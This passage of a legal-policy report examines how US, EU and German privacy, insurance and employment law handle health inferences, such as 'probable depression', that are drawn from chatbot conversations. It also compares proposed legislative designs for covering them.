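Colorado's new law is narrower than the one it replaced, which would have required employers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The new law's future is also uncertain, because Elon Musk's company xAI can resume its lawsuit once the state finishes its rules.

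### What a rejected applicant can prove

A rejection email usually gives no reason. One of Mobley's rejections arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied, which suggested that software made the decision. The timing did not show which data the software used. Kistler complained about the same lack of information from Eightfold, saying, "I think I deserve to know what's being collected about me."

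The FCRA should help, because it requires an employer to give an applicant a copy of a consumer report before rejecting them over it. But this only works if the employer and the seller accept that the score is a consumer report. If they don't, the applicant may never learn enough to challenge them.

The 40-year-old would learn from most notices about AI in hiring that an employer used software, but not that the software had analysed a conversation about low mood. From October 2027, Connecticut will require notices to list the categories of personal data that the software analyses, according to Epstein Becker Green. A category such as "online conversations" would at least give an applicant a reason to ask questions.

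Once a case reaches court, plaintiffs can demand documents. In May 2026, a magistrate judge in the Workday case held that attorney-client privilege may protect bias tests prepared at the request of Workday's lawyers, but not the underlying facts about how its tools performed. Applicants could get useful evidence this way, but only after they have found enough to keep the lawsuit from being dismissed.

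### What happens to the applicant's low mood

The 40-year-old would have the strongest claim if, before making an offer, an employer bought a report labelling them depressed and rejected them because of it. The employer would probably have made an unlawful medical inquiry and discriminated over a perceived impairment. If the seller was a reporting agency, the employer would also have needed the applicant's written permission.

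The result is less certain if a manager reads the messages in a public chat. A few weeks of low mood may not be an impairment, and the manager could claim to have thought the applicant was unhappy or unenthusiastic rather than ill. The applicant would need evidence that the manager suspected depression, such as an email to a colleague.

After making an offer, the employer could lawfully ask about depression as part of its standard medical questions. But for most office jobs, it could not justify withdrawing the offer because the applicant described a few weeks of low mood.

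## Does privacy law treat an inference as sensitive data?

European Union law and Washington State's health privacy law both treat a model's conclusion about someone's health as sensitive data. The law in most other US states is less clear. Many US privacy laws also exempt information that insurers handle under financial privacy rules, and some European countries let insurers use health data without explicit consent, so an inference may lose much of its protection when an insurer uses it.

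### Why HIPAA seldom covers a chatbot

HIPAA applies to hospitals, doctors, health plans, and contractors that handle patient data for them. If a hospital hires a company to run a chatbot for its patients, HIPAA generally covers the conversations and anything the model infers from them. It generally doesn't cover conversations on an ordinary ChatGPT account, because OpenAI isn't working for the user's doctor.

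Medical records can lose HIPAA's protection too. In January 2026, OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for health questions and invited people to upload their records to it. Cohen told Harvard Law Today that people who do this may have to rely on the company's own privacy terms. Those terms can change, and he cited the genetic testing company 23andMe, which he said had tried to change its terms retroactively.

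HIPAA does not cover life and disability insurers. It does cover health insurers, but it mainly limits what they do with patient information and does not stop them from buying other data about people. Geoghegan and Winters describe a 2018 ProPublica investigation into data brokers that supplied health insurers with personal details and predictions. One supposed link was that people who bought plus-size clothing might be at risk of depression. HIPAA does not stop a broker from drawing that conclusion, even if the evidence is weak.

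### What the Federal Trade Commission can do

The FTC fills part of this gap by suing companies over unfair or deceptive practices. In 2023, it alleged that GoodRx, which offers discounts on prescriptions, had shared information about users' medications and health conditions with Facebook, Google and other companies for advertising. GoodRx agreed to pay $1.5 million. The same year, BetterHelp, an online counselling service, agreed to pay $7.8 million over allegations that it had promised users privacy and then given their email addresses and health questionnaire answers to advertising companies.

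BetterHelp is the closer comparison with a chatbot, because people told it about their mental health. It also shows that a health inference may need very little data. An email address is not medical information by itself, but if it is on a counselling service's customer list, its owner has probably sought help.

In a 2024 complaint, the FTC also alleged that Gravy Analytics, a data broker, had sold sensitive characteristics, including medical decisions, that it inferred from people's locations. The company settled. A broker that sold "probable depression" labels derived from chats might face a similar complaint.

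These cases give the applicant limited help. Individuals cannot sue under the FTC Act, and a settlement does not bind other companies. A deception claim is also harder to make against a company whose privacy policy openly allows the sharing. Because federal law leaves most insurance regulation to the states, the FTC could more easily pursue the seller of a chat-based score than the insurer that bought it.

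### Washington's law on health inferences

The *Washington My Health My Data Act* (2023) protects information that identifies a person's past, present or future physical or mental health status. This includes information that a company derives from non-health data, such as "proxy, derivative, inferred, or emergent data", if the company uses it to link the person to a health condition. A label of "probable depression" or a forecast of depression would almost certainly qualify.

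The Act also defines collecting data to include inferring it, so a company needs consent before it infers someone's health, unless it has to do so to provide something the person asked for. A chatbot could reasonably consider whether a user was depressed to answer a question about low mood, but that would not justify saving a depression score for advertisers. A clause in the company's general terms of use does not count as consent, and the company needs separate consent to share the data.

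Selling the data requires a signed authorisation that names the buyer, describes the data and explains the purpose. The authorisation expires after a year, and a company cannot refuse to serve someone who won't sign. Data brokers would find it very difficult to get these signatures, since most people do not know which brokers have their chats.

The law is weaker against proxies, even though its text mentions them. The Washington State Office of the Attorney General's *Protecting Washingtonians Personal Health Data and Privacy* gives the example of a retailer that calculated a "pregnancy prediction score" from customers' purchases. The score is health data, but a record of a toilet paper purchase is not if the retailer draws no conclusion about the buyer's health. Suppose an insurer uses a pricing model and charges the 40-year-old more because they asked how life insurance works. If the model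 never labels anyone as ill, the insurer could argue that it did not use the question to identify the applicant's health.

The Act also does not treat a transfer of health data as a sale when a buyer takes over a bankrupt chatbot company's assets, provided the transaction complies with the rest of the law. Users of a service such as Character.AI would therefore not have to sign anything before their chats moved to a new owner.

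The attorney general and individuals can sue over violations, but individuals have to sue under the state's consumer protection law, which requires an injury to their "business or property". A higher premium would probably qualify, but distress at learning that a company had labelled them depressed would not.

### California's right to see inferences

California's main privacy act gives people a right to see what a company has concluded about them. *Opinion No. 20-303* (Bonta and Lee, 2022), from the state attorney general's office, sets out a two-part test for inferences. Under this test, an inference is personal information if it is drawn from the kinds of data listed in the act and the company uses it to create a profile of the person. The test applies whether the company made the inference itself or bought it.

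The second part of the test excludes trivial conclusions. For example, a shop has not profiled a customer if it works out their full postcode to deliver a parcel and then deletes it. But a company that infers a customer's propensities has profiled the customer and must disclose the inference if asked.

Bonta and Lee rejected the argument that people can see only the information they supplied, because the act covers information that a company collects "about" a consumer, which is broader than information collected from them. They also concluded that a company may keep its algorithm secret but must prove that a particular inference is itself a trade secret before withholding it. Courts usually give an attorney general's opinion considerable weight, though they do not have to follow it.

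A company can still use an inference after showing it to the person it describes. Californians can also ask a company to correct inaccurate information or limit its use of sensitive information, including health information, but they have to know which company to ask. A California law on medical confidentiality protects information about an "inferred or diagnosed" mental health disorder. It covers apps marketed as offering mental health services, so it would usually not cover a general chatbot.

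### How an insurer could escape these laws

Washington's health privacy act exempts personal information governed by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal financial privacy law, or by the state insurance commissioner's privacy rules. Gramm-Leach-Bliley covers personal information that financial institutions, including insurers, obtain when they provide a financial product. Once a life insurer had a chat-based score in an applicant's file, it would have a good argument that the Washington act no longer applied to the score. Gramm-Leach-Bliley would not replace that protection, because it mostly covers privacy notices, data security and sharing with other companies, and does not limit what an insurer may infer or use to set a price.

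But Washington exempts certain data, not insurers as companies, so a chatbot company or broker would still need the applicant's signed authorisation before selling the score to an insurer. The Act could therefore prevent the insurer from getting scores even if it did not control how the insurer used them. A seller might avoid the authorisation requirement by accepting that its scores are consumer reports, since the Act also exempts data governed by the FCRA, but it would then have to follow the FCRA's rules.

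California similarly exempts data covered by financial, credit reporting and medical privacy laws. Its privacy regulator has clarified that insurers must follow the state's privacy act for information that the Insurance Code does not cover, such as data about website visitors who don't apply for a policy.

Other states exempt whole companies from their privacy laws. Colorado's rules require consent for many "sensitive data inferences", including those about health, but its privacy act exempts financial institutions covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which include insurers. Connecticut recently gave people a right to see inferences about them, but it also exempts insurers. In both states, an applicant might be able to challenge a health inference made by an advertiser but not one made by an insurer.

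### Does data "reveal" what a model can infer from it?

Many states define sensitive data as data that "reveals" a trait such as a health diagnosis, which can make it hard to apply their privacy laws to inferences. In StateScoop's *AI-driven data inferencing is outpacing state privacy protections, watchdogs warn*, Nicholas Stewart, who runs a criminal justice reform organisation, argues that privacy law covers what people share and what companies sell but "does not govern what they infer". This fairly describes the difficulty in those states but is too sweeping for Washington, California and Colorado.

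Eric Null of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, argues that if a company could infer a sensitive trait from some data, the data must have revealed it, so the original data should get the extra protection too. On this reading, the applicant's messages about low mood would be sensitive data once a model inferred depression from them.

A company could argue that a guess reveals nothing, especially a wrong one, and that low mood is not a diagnosis. Clearer wording in state laws could prevent this dispute. European courts have largely settled it.

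### What European courts count as health data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives extra protection to "special categories" of data, including data about health, genetics, sexual orientation and political opinions. Companies may not use this data unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. The GDPR's introductory text lists "disease risk" as an example of health data, so a forecast that someone will become depressed gets the same protection as a current diagnosis, unlike under US disability law.

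The Court of Justice of the European Union has extended this protection to indirect clues in three cases.

In 2022, the Court of Justice of the European Union considered a Lithuanian law that required some people in publicly funded organisations to declare their interests, including their partner's name, for publication online (C-184/20). A name is not normally sensitive, but a partner's name can suggest someone's sexual orientation. The Court held that data is sensitive if it can reveal such a trait through "an intellectual operation involving comparison or deduction".

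In 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on Meta's practice of linking people's Facebook accounts with their visits to other websites and apps (C-252/21). A visit to a dating site or a political party's site could reveal a protected trait. The Court held that the GDPR's ban on processing sensitive data applies whether or not the information is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to learn it. If a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, the ban covers the whole set even if only one item is sensitive. Chat logs often mix the two, with messages about low mood alongside recipes and spreadsheets.

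The third case, from 2024, concerned a German pharmacist who sold non-prescription medicines through Amazon (C-21/23). The Court held that customers' orders were health data because the medicines were probably for the customers themselves, even though some might have been buying for someone else. By the same reasoning, a question about a spouse's tremor could be health data even if a model wrongly attributed the tremor to the user.

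These rulings would very probably cover a label of "probable depression", whether or not it was accurate. They are harder to apply to the question about how life insurance works, which reveals nothing about health by itself. An applicant could argue that the question became health data when an insurer's model used it as a predictor of illness. A serious objection to the Court's broad approach is that models can find weak signs of health in almost anything, including shopping and bedtimes, and if all of it were sensitive, the special protection would lose much of its point.

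### The proposal to narrow European law

In November 2025, the European Commission came close to removing this protection. A leaked draft of its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU technology law, would have given extra protection only to data that "directly reveals" a sensitive trait. According to PYMNTS, the draft excluded information derived through an "intellectual operation involving comparison, cross-referencing, collation or deduction", wording very close to the Court's in the Lithuanian case.

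The Ada Lovelace Institute (2025), a British research organisation, gave the example of a courier company that tracks its employees' phones, notices one employee's regular lunchtime visits to a clinic and infers an illness. Under the draft, that inference would have lost its special protection, and the employer could have kept it on file for decisions about promotion. The draft would still have treated a statement such as "I have depression" as sensitive, but not a model's inference of depression from messages about low mood.

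The Commission dropped this change from the proposal it published on November 19 (Brandstätter, 2025, *Simplifying of EU privacy rules leaves sensitive data definition untouched*). Anu Talus, who chaired the European Data Protection Board, said the next day that she was "quite relieved" (Newman, 2025, *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*).

The published proposal would, however, let companies leave some sensitive data in AI systems if removing it took disproportionate effort. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, argues that this exception would weaken protection for both explicit and inferred sensitive data. That seems right for a chatbot company that keeps health information in its systems. But under the Commission's text, the company would have to prevent the data from appearing in outputs or reaching other companies, so it could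 not use the exception to sell an insurer labels that identify users as depressed.

The proposal could also make it harder for people to find out what has been inferred about them. The Commission wants to let companies refuse some requests for personal data made for purposes other than data protection. An insurer might use this to withhold a file from an applicant who wanted it to challenge a refusal. The EDPB and EDPS (2026), the EU's data protection regulators, objected that the purpose of a request should not determine whether it is abusive.

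None of this is law yet. EU governments agreed their joint position on October 21, 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that they kept the existing definition of personal data but supported allowing the use of sensitive data in AI training with safeguards. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position. The European Parliament still has to agree its own position before it can negotiate with the governments. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reported that Parliament's position was due in February, but *Digital Omnibus*, by the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reports that talks in Parliament have since paused because its largest political group is split.

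### When a score is already a decision

The GDPR also restricts decisions that a computer makes without meaningful human involvement, if they have legal or similarly significant effects. A refusal of life or disability insurance would probably qualify. Companies may make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if the law authorises them or if the person explicitly consents. If a decision uses health data, the company generally needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest, even if the decision is necessary for a contract.

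In the SCHUFA case (C-634/21, 2023), a bank refused a woman a loan because of a score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau. The EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. A company that scored chats for insurers could therefore be responsible for the decision, even if the insurer sent the refusal.

The rule would help an applicant less if the insurer used the score only to refer the application to an underwriter, because the applicant would have to show that the score largely determined the result.

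In 2025, the Court explained what a company must tell people about these decisions (C-203/22). An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to a clear explanation of how the system had used her data to reach its result. The company could not simply hand over a complicated formula, but it might meet the requirement by explaining how different data would have changed the outcome. If it claimed the explanation would expose a trade secret, it had to give the information to a regulator or court, which would weigh her right to an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

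A useful explanation for the 40-year-old might be that, without the messages about low mood, the insurer would have offered the standard price. The Digital Omnibus would make it easier for companies to argue that an automated decision is necessary for a contract, even if a person could have made it. The regulators want the GDPR to keep its general ban on such decisions, according to Cuatrecasas' *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal*.

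### How consent and national law can let insurers in

Life insurers routinely need health data, and one way European law lets them use it is with explicit consent, which applicants often give on the application form. Under the GDPR, consent must be specific and freely given, and regulators are suspicious when a company makes a contract conditional on data it does not need. An insurer that demanded an applicant's chat logs would have trouble explaining why it could not ask about their health instead. Employers have an even weaker case for relying on consent, because people who need a job can rarely refuse freely.

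Some countries do not rely on consent for insurers' use of health data. Irish law allows it where it is "necessary and proportionate" for an insurance policy. Dutch law lets insurers use health data to assess a risk if the applicant has not objected. Using chats would still have to be necessary for that purpose, but neither country's rule specifically excludes inferred traits.

Germany is much stricter about where the data comes from. Under its Insurance Contract Act, insurers may collect a person's health data from third parties only if the person consents, the information is necessary, and the source is on a list that includes doctors, hospitals, care homes, other insurers and public authorities. Chatbot companies and data brokers are not on the list. A German life insurer therefore could not lawfully buy the applicant's depression score from a broker, even if the applicant had consented.

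But if the insurer's own form asked about low mood, German privacy law would not let the applicant hide it.

### What the applicant could demand in Washington and Germany

Suppose the 40-year-old suspects that an insurer or employer has seen a score based on their chats.

| Whom they could ask | In Washington State | In Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot company | Their health data, including inferences; a list of every company that received it; deletion | Their data, including inferences; the names of recipients; correction and, in many cases, deletion |
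| Data broker | The same, unless the FCRA governs the data; no sale without signed authorisation | The same, plus any available information about where the broker got the data |
| Life or disability insurer | Probably nothing under the health privacy law; under the FCRA, notice if a consumer report led to a worse offer | A copy of their data and its source; an explanation and human review of an automated decision |
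| Prospective employer | Probably nothing under the health privacy law; a copy of any consumer report before a rejection based on it | A copy of their data, including any score, and its source |

In Washington, an applicant would do best to start with the chatbot company. It must answer a request within 45 days, extendable once by another 45, and its list of recipients must include a way to contact each of them. The applicant could then send requests to those companies. If the applicant asked the chatbot company to delete their health data, it would have to pass the request on, and the recipients would have to comply too. If a browser extension copied the chats, the chatbot company would not know who had them, so it could not list those recipients or pass the deletion request on to them.

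Washington's Act also excludes people "acting in an employment context". An employer would probably argue that this exclusion covers job applicants. The applicant could reply that they were at home asking the chatbot a personal question, and that argument might help against the company that sold the conversation.

In Germany, the applicant could start by sending an access request to the insurer or employer. Companies normally have a month to answer, with up to two more for complicated requests, and they must disclose what they know about the data's source. The Court of Justice held in another case that people are generally entitled to the names of companies that received their data, not just categories such as "marketing partners".

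An applicant in Germany could also ask the insurer to correct a false label. That would be simple if the file listed a diagnosis of depression, but harder if it gave a 60% probability of depression, because the insurer could call that an accurate record of the model's estimate.

An applicant might also claim compensation. Austria's postal service once estimated people's political leanings from statistics, and one man sued because he was offended by the party it had linked him with. The Court of Justice held in 2023 that a breach of the GDPR was not enough by itself and that he had to show actual harm, though it did not have to be serious. An applicant who had lost a job or paid a higher premium because of a label would have a more obvious loss, but would still need to prove that the label caused it.

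## Which legal design would cover inferences drawn from chats?

A law that barred insurers and employers from using chat logs, or anything calculated from them, would cover more inferred traits than a law that lists the traits it protects. It would probably cost insurers little, since none appears to set prices using chats today. Its main weakness is that insurers could infer the same traits from other data, such as web searches. Two bills introduced in the US Congress in 2026 would restrict the sale of chats, but neither would stop an insurer from using chats it had already obtained.

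### Do the reasons for protecting genes apply to chats?

Genetic exceptionalism is the idea that genetic information needs different rules from other health information. The bioethicist Thomas Murray began using the term after serving on a US task force on genetics and insurance in the 1990s. Murray recalls in *Is Genetic Exceptionalism Past Its Sell-By Date?* that the task force set out to show what made genetic information different and found none of the arguments convincing. It recommended that nobody should lose health coverage because of their past, present or future health, whether or not genes were involved.

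Legislators mostly passed laws specific to genes. Rothstein's *Genetic Exceptionalism and Legislative Pragmatism* reviews seven reasons for doing so and gives most weight to the political one, that a narrow law is easier to pass than a general one. The other reasons still help show which parts of genetic law are worth copying for chats.

A common argument for protecting genetic information is that nobody chooses their genes. Wachter and Mittelstadt's *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* cites the objection that people don't choose their talent or intelligence either, yet employers may select for both. Depression is also largely unchosen, so the argument supports protecting it about as well as it supports protecting genes. The argument is less persuasive for heavy drinking, because people have some control over how much they drink, and insurers openly charge smokers more.

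Genetic information also reveals something about relatives. A chat about a parent's Huntington's disease likewise reveals that the 40-year-old's siblings may be at risk, even if they have never used a chatbot. The messages about low mood reveal much less about the family. Murray thinks the importance of the family link depends on the decision being made. A newborn's BRCA1 result may warn the mother about her own risk, but the link matters less when an insurer is deciding whether to cover the child's cancer treatment.

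Genes can also predict illness in healthy people. Rothstein traces much of the problem to two delays, one between finding a gene and finding a treatment, and the other between a positive test and the first symptoms. Huntington's involves both, which gives insurers a reason to avoid people who test positive but are still well. The delays matter less for depression, because doctors can treat it and a model usually infers that a person already has it. They would matter for dementia inferred from chats. A chat inference is also much more likely to be wrong than a test for the Huntington's variant, so an insurer has a weaker reason to use it.

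The deterrence argument applies best, although nobody seems to have measured whether fear of insurers stops people from describing symptoms to a chatbot. That fear would arise whether the conversation was about a gene, low mood or drinking, so it is a reason to protect the whole conversation and not just certain traits.

People usually know that they have taken a genetic test, but they may have no idea what a model has inferred about them from their chats. In the study by Monteiro and colleagues, 15 of the 18 participants raised concerns about how the system could have known something. *Inferences and the Right to Privacy* examines whether someone who gives up privacy over one fact also gives it up over whatever follows from that fact, a question on which philosophers disagree. The 40-year-old has a fairly strong claim whichever view is right, because they told a chatbot about their low mood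 and never agreed to tell an insurer.

Rothstein sets three conditions for a law that singles out one kind of health information. Legislators must be able to define it clearly, record-keepers must be able to separate it cheaply from other information, and there must be a compelling reason to treat it differently. Genetic information does badly on the first two because almost every disease has a genetic component and hospitals keep genetic information mixed with other information. Chat logs are easier to define and are usually kept outside medical records. But a law covering "any health trait a model might infer" would have the same problems as a law on genetic information.

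### Protecting a listed trait

Most genetic discrimination laws name a type of information and forbid insurers or employers to act on it. A law like this can cover a model's guess as well as a person's own statement, but only if it defines that information to include inferences.

Canada's genetic discrimination law shows how much a law's coverage depends on its definitions. In *Genetic discrimination in insurance and employment based on personalized risk stratification*, Reveiz, Bouhouita-Guermech and colleagues (2025) considered a program that estimates a woman's risk of breast cancer from common gene variants, family history, breast density and lifestyle. The researchers used it to sort women into three risk levels. Reveiz and colleagues concluded that the law might not protect a woman's risk level, because that level is not strictly the result of a genetic test. Canadian courts consider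 a law's purpose but give great weight to the ordinary meaning of precise wording.

The women were also uncertain. Of 3,055 who had recently received their risk level, 49% thought it could affect a woman's ability to buy insurance. All of them had chosen to be assessed, so the survey doesn't measure how many others stayed away.

A legislature could close this gap by treating any estimate that a person has, or will develop, a listed condition as protected information. This still wouldn't cover proxies, since an insurer's pricing model could set higher prices for people who asked about care homes without estimating anyone's health. Prince and Schwarcz consider bans on obvious proxies ineffective.

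An investigator can search an insurer's files for a label such as "probable depression", but would generally need to know which customers have a condition to expose a proxy for it. The cost to insurers depends on which conditions the law protects, because protecting a common condition raises premiums much more than protecting a rare one.

### Barring chat logs as a source

A source ban would stop insurers and employers from obtaining or using a person's chat log, or any score derived from it, whatever trait the score described. It would cover the 40-year-old's messages about Huntington's and low mood, as well as the question about how life insurance works, which a law about health data might not cover. The ban would apply to that question without anyone having to prove what it was a proxy for.

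Germany's limits on where insurers may get health data, which rule out chatbot companies and data brokers, are already a partial version.

The easiest way around a ban on using chats is to use other data, such as a person's searches, purchases and location, which may support the same inference. An insurer could also buy a score without knowing that it was based partly on chats. Legislators could respond by requiring sellers to certify their sources and insurers to keep the certificates.

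Breaches of a law about data sources would be easier to detect than breaches of a law about traits. Buying data leaves contracts and payment records, which a regulator could check without working out how the pricing model reached its result. Colorado already requires life insurers to keep an inventory of their external data. But a hiring manager who read a publicly shared chat would leave much less evidence.

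Legislators would have to decide whether applicants can consent to the use of their chats. If they could, an insurer might offer a discount to people whose chat logs suggest low risk, and those who refused to share theirs would pay more. Australia's genetic law treats such an incentive as soliciting the information, and a law about chats could do the same. It would also need an exception for messages that people send to the insurer's own chatbot when they apply or make a claim.

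Insurers could reasonably object that the ban is arbitrary because they may already ask about depression on the application form. But the form shows applicants what the insurer wants to know and lets them answer for themselves, while a model reading an old chat may attribute a spouse's symptoms to the user. The ban would take away one possible way for insurers to catch people who lie on the form, but in the earlier example this had only a small effect on premiums.

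### Barring a use

Legislators could instead restrict what insurers and employers may base a decision on, whatever the source. Prince and Schwarcz suggest allowing companies to use only the factors that the law approves, rather than any factor it doesn't prohibit. The Affordable Care Act takes this approach in the individual and small-group markets, where health is not an approved factor. A price based on chats would be unlawful there even if nobody could tell whether it reflected health.

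Under a law that limits insurers to a list of approved pricing factors, proxies could enter only through those factors. An insurer could, for example, draw its pricing areas around less healthy neighbourhoods. A regulator could find most other breaches by comparing the insurer's pricing formula with the list.

The effect on life insurance would depend on what the list contained. If it left out health information altogether, premiums might rise a great deal. If it included application answers, medical records and prescription histories, insurers could keep using most of what they use now. They would need permission for anything new, which could delay the use of data that would let more applicants skip a blood test.

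A use ban can also be limited to policies below a certain amount of cover. Rensink and colleagues explain that some countries, mostly in Europe, let life and disability insurers ask for genetic results only above a financial threshold. This is meant to protect people with ordinary needs while limiting adverse selection. A threshold makes less sense for an inference the applicant has never seen, because they can't buy a larger policy in response to it.

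An approved list would be harder to write for hiring, since relevant skills vary from job to job. A legislature could instead restrict employers to health information that bears on whether someone can do the work, as US disability law partly does. This would have little effect on insurance premiums, but it would be harder to enforce than a rule on insurance pricing, because managers don't write down their reasons for rejecting someone the way insurers write down a pricing formula.

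A vaguer law would avoid lists. Wilkinson, in *Genetic Information Important but Not Exceptional*, argues that proposals to "legislate for fairness" instead of passing laws about genes rest on a misunderstanding of how people draft and interpret legislation. Lawmakers still have to decide what insurers may do with the information. A rule that insurers must use chat inferences "fairly" would have the same defect, because an insurer and an applicant can both call their preferred price fair.

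### Barring sale: two bills in Congress

One bill before the U.S. Congress, the *Health and Location Data Protection Act of 2026*, would bar data brokers from selling or sharing people's health or location data, "whether declared or inferred", and would bar anyone from supplying such data to a broker. It defines health data to include past, present and future conditions, and health questions that people ask an AI system. It would therefore cover the 40-year-old's question about Huntington's, a label of "probable depression" and a forecast of future illness. It probably would not cover the question about life insurance, unless the FTC used its power to add categories of data that reveal health.

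But the bill appears to allow a chatbot company to sell its own users' chats straight to a life insurer. The bill defines a data broker as a company that trades in data it did not collect directly from the people concerned. The chatbot company would not fit that definition, and the insurer would fit it only if it passed the data on for payment or something else of value. The bill also does not restrict what the insurer does with the chats afterwards.

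Applicants could also waive the protection. The bill permits any disclosure that a person validly authorises under rules borrowed from HIPAA. Life insurers already ask applicants to sign authorisations for medical records, and they could add chat logs to the form. This exception would limit the burden on insurers, because brokers could keep supplying prescription histories that applicants had agreed to release.

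A company could have to pay up to 15% of its ultimate parent's revenue for the previous year. The FTC, state attorneys general and affected individuals could all sue, and the six-year time limit would start only when the plaintiff learned the facts. The delayed start helps because people seldom discover these sales, but many would still never learn enough to sue because neither the buyer nor the seller would have much reason to report one.

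The second bill, U.S. Congress' *People-First Chatbot Act* (2026), would close part of the gap by banning chatbot providers from selling users' chat logs. Providers also could not use the logs to target advertising or, with some exceptions, keep them for more than five years. But the ban would not apply to a browser extension that copied the chats or a broker that resold them. It would not apply to an insurer either, unless the insurer offered its own chatbot that could discuss many topics.

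The chatbot bill protects inferences less strongly than chat logs. A provider could not use a profile of someone's "personality or behavioral characteristic" beyond what was necessary to fulfil the user's request. The bill defines profiling to include inferring "emotional vulnerability", so this limit might cover a depression label. It may not cover an estimate that someone carries the Huntington's variant, which does not seem to be a personality or behavioural trait.

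A provider might therefore argue that it could sell that estimate as a separate score, since the ban on selling covers "the chat log", which means prompts, replies and records of them. A user could answer that the bill also counts letting another company use the data as selling. The bill would be clearer if it banned the sale of inferences.

*People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026), the model text behind the House bill, would ban providers from profiling users beyond what a request requires. The House bill bans only the use of the resulting profile, so a provider could still build and keep a file of inferred traits, which a hacker might later steal.

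The House bill would also give users a right to download their chat logs in a readable format. This would help people check what a company holds, but it would also make it easier for insurers to ask applicants for their logs. The bill forbids providers to penalise users who download their logs, but it does not stop insurers from rejecting applicants who refuse to share them. If a provider sold a user's log, the user could claim actual damages or up to $10,000 per violation, whichever was greater, and a court could award more for a deliberate violation.

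Neither bill is close to becoming law. Representative Mary Gay Scanlon introduced the data broker bill in the House on June 25, and U.S. Congress records show that Senator Elizabeth Warren introduced a Senate bill with the same title on July 13. Representatives Valerie Foushee and Greg Casar introduced the chatbot bill on July 9, according to the Office of Congresswoman Valerie Foushee's *Reps. Foushee, Casar Introduce Legislation to Protect Children and Americans’ Privacy* (2026). All three went to committees and do not seem to have advanced since. They will lapse when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, but their sponsors can reintroduce them.

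### Testing outcomes for disparity

A regulator could compare outcomes across groups, regardless of whether the data came from chats, shopping or something else. For example, it might check whether people with depression pay more than other customers who are similar on the factors insurers are allowed to use. This could reveal a proxy that the insurer had not noticed.

An accurate proxy for illness also predicts claims, so an insurer could often defend using one by showing its business value. Prince and Schwarcz consider traditional disparate impact law ineffective against such proxies. They see more potential in requiring companies to collect and disclose data about who has the protected trait, and in requiring models that isolate the predictive power of permitted data. The discrimination-free price described earlier is one way to isolate it.

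*Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions* suggests that lawmakers could gradually develop caps on how strongly a variable may act as a proxy. In the earlier pricing example, 30% of people who discussed a topic had a certain condition, compared with 2% of the rest, so their odds of having it were about 21 times as high. A cap of three times the odds would exclude that topic. But three independent clues that each multiplied the odds by 2.5 would all pass, and a model that combined them would multiply the odds by almost 16. A cap would therefore have to apply to the final score as well as to each variable.

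Outcome tests also miss some people. Even a large insurer may have too few customers with Huntington's disease to show a reliable pattern. And a comparison between people with and without depression would miss anyone a model had wrongly labelled depressed, because their higher prices would count towards the average for people without it.

Insurers would also have to pay for the tests and obtain sensitive data about their customers to run them. The same article argues that plaintiffs are best placed to keep companies honest, but only if they can see the testing data. In Colorado, the documents insurers give the regulator are confidential.

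### A right to reasonable inferences

Rights of notice and challenge depend on the affected person to spot a mistake. Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, of the Oxford Internet Institute, argue that European data protection law gives people some control over the data companies collect but very little over how companies evaluate them. They propose a "right to reasonable inferences" to fill that gap.

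The right would apply to high-risk inferences. An inference would qualify if it invaded someone's privacy or damaged their reputation, or if it was hard to verify and a company used it for an important decision. A life insurer's label of "probable depression" would probably qualify on both grounds. Before using such inferences on a large scale, a company would have to explain:

- why the data is an acceptable basis for the inference
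- why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the decision
- whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable

The company would also have to disclose how far it relied on known proxies for sensitive traits. It could not do this fully without knowing what its model was using.

People could then challenge an inference. In an example from Wachter and Mittelstadt, a company infers that Jessie owns a home, and a document could disprove this. If the company predicts that Jade will default on a loan within five years, nothing can disprove that yet. Jade could still object that the data was irrelevant or incomplete, and supply more. The company would not have to change its conclusion, because the right is meant to leave decisions with it.

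Such a right would work best against unreliable inferences. An insurer using the hypothetical screening tool described earlier would have to defend a label that was wrong about 70% of the people who received it. It could much more easily show that a parent's Huntington's disease is relevant to life insurance. Genetic law forbids some accurate predictions, while this right would forbid an accurate prediction only if the data or the purpose was unacceptable. Wachter and Mittelstadt do not want companies alone to decide what is proportionate. If an outside reviewer decided that private conversations were never an acceptable basis for pricing, the right would become a source ban.

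Germany set a precedent in 2010, when it began requiring companies that calculated credit scores to use scientifically sound methods and relevant data, and barred them from relying on a person's address alone. That provision is no longer in force. Companies could also obstruct the proposed right by refusing to reveal how their models work on the grounds that this is a trade secret. Since the proposal was made in 2019, the EU's highest court has strengthened people's rights to an explanation and extended protection to data that indirectly reveals health. But European law still has no general duty to justify an inference before using it.

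Insurers' main costs would be preparing the evidence and answering objections. A right to challenge inferences would also leave many people dissatisfied, because it helps only those who want wrong inferences corrected. Some participants in Monteiro and colleagues' study wanted this, but others accepted that an inference was right and wanted to restrict who could use it. They would need a ban on the source, use or sale.

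### How each design would treat the applicant

The table applies a law or proposal of each type to three things: the applicant's messages about the parent's disease, their messages about low mood, and a model's estimate from the conversation that they carry the Huntington's variant. A source ban combined with a right to know which outside data led to a worse offer would cover all three for this applicant. Insurers could still ask about the parent's disease and the low mood on the application form wherever the law now lets them.

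| Design | Example | Parent's disease | Low mood | Estimated gene status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect a listed trait | GINA, for employers | Protected | Not protected | Probably protected if it depends on the parent's illness |
| Protect a listed trait | Genetic test rules for life insurers in Canada, the UK and Australia | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected |
| Bar a source | Germany's limits on where insurers get health data | Insurer may not buy it from a broker | Insurer may not buy it from a broker | Insurer may not buy it from a broker |
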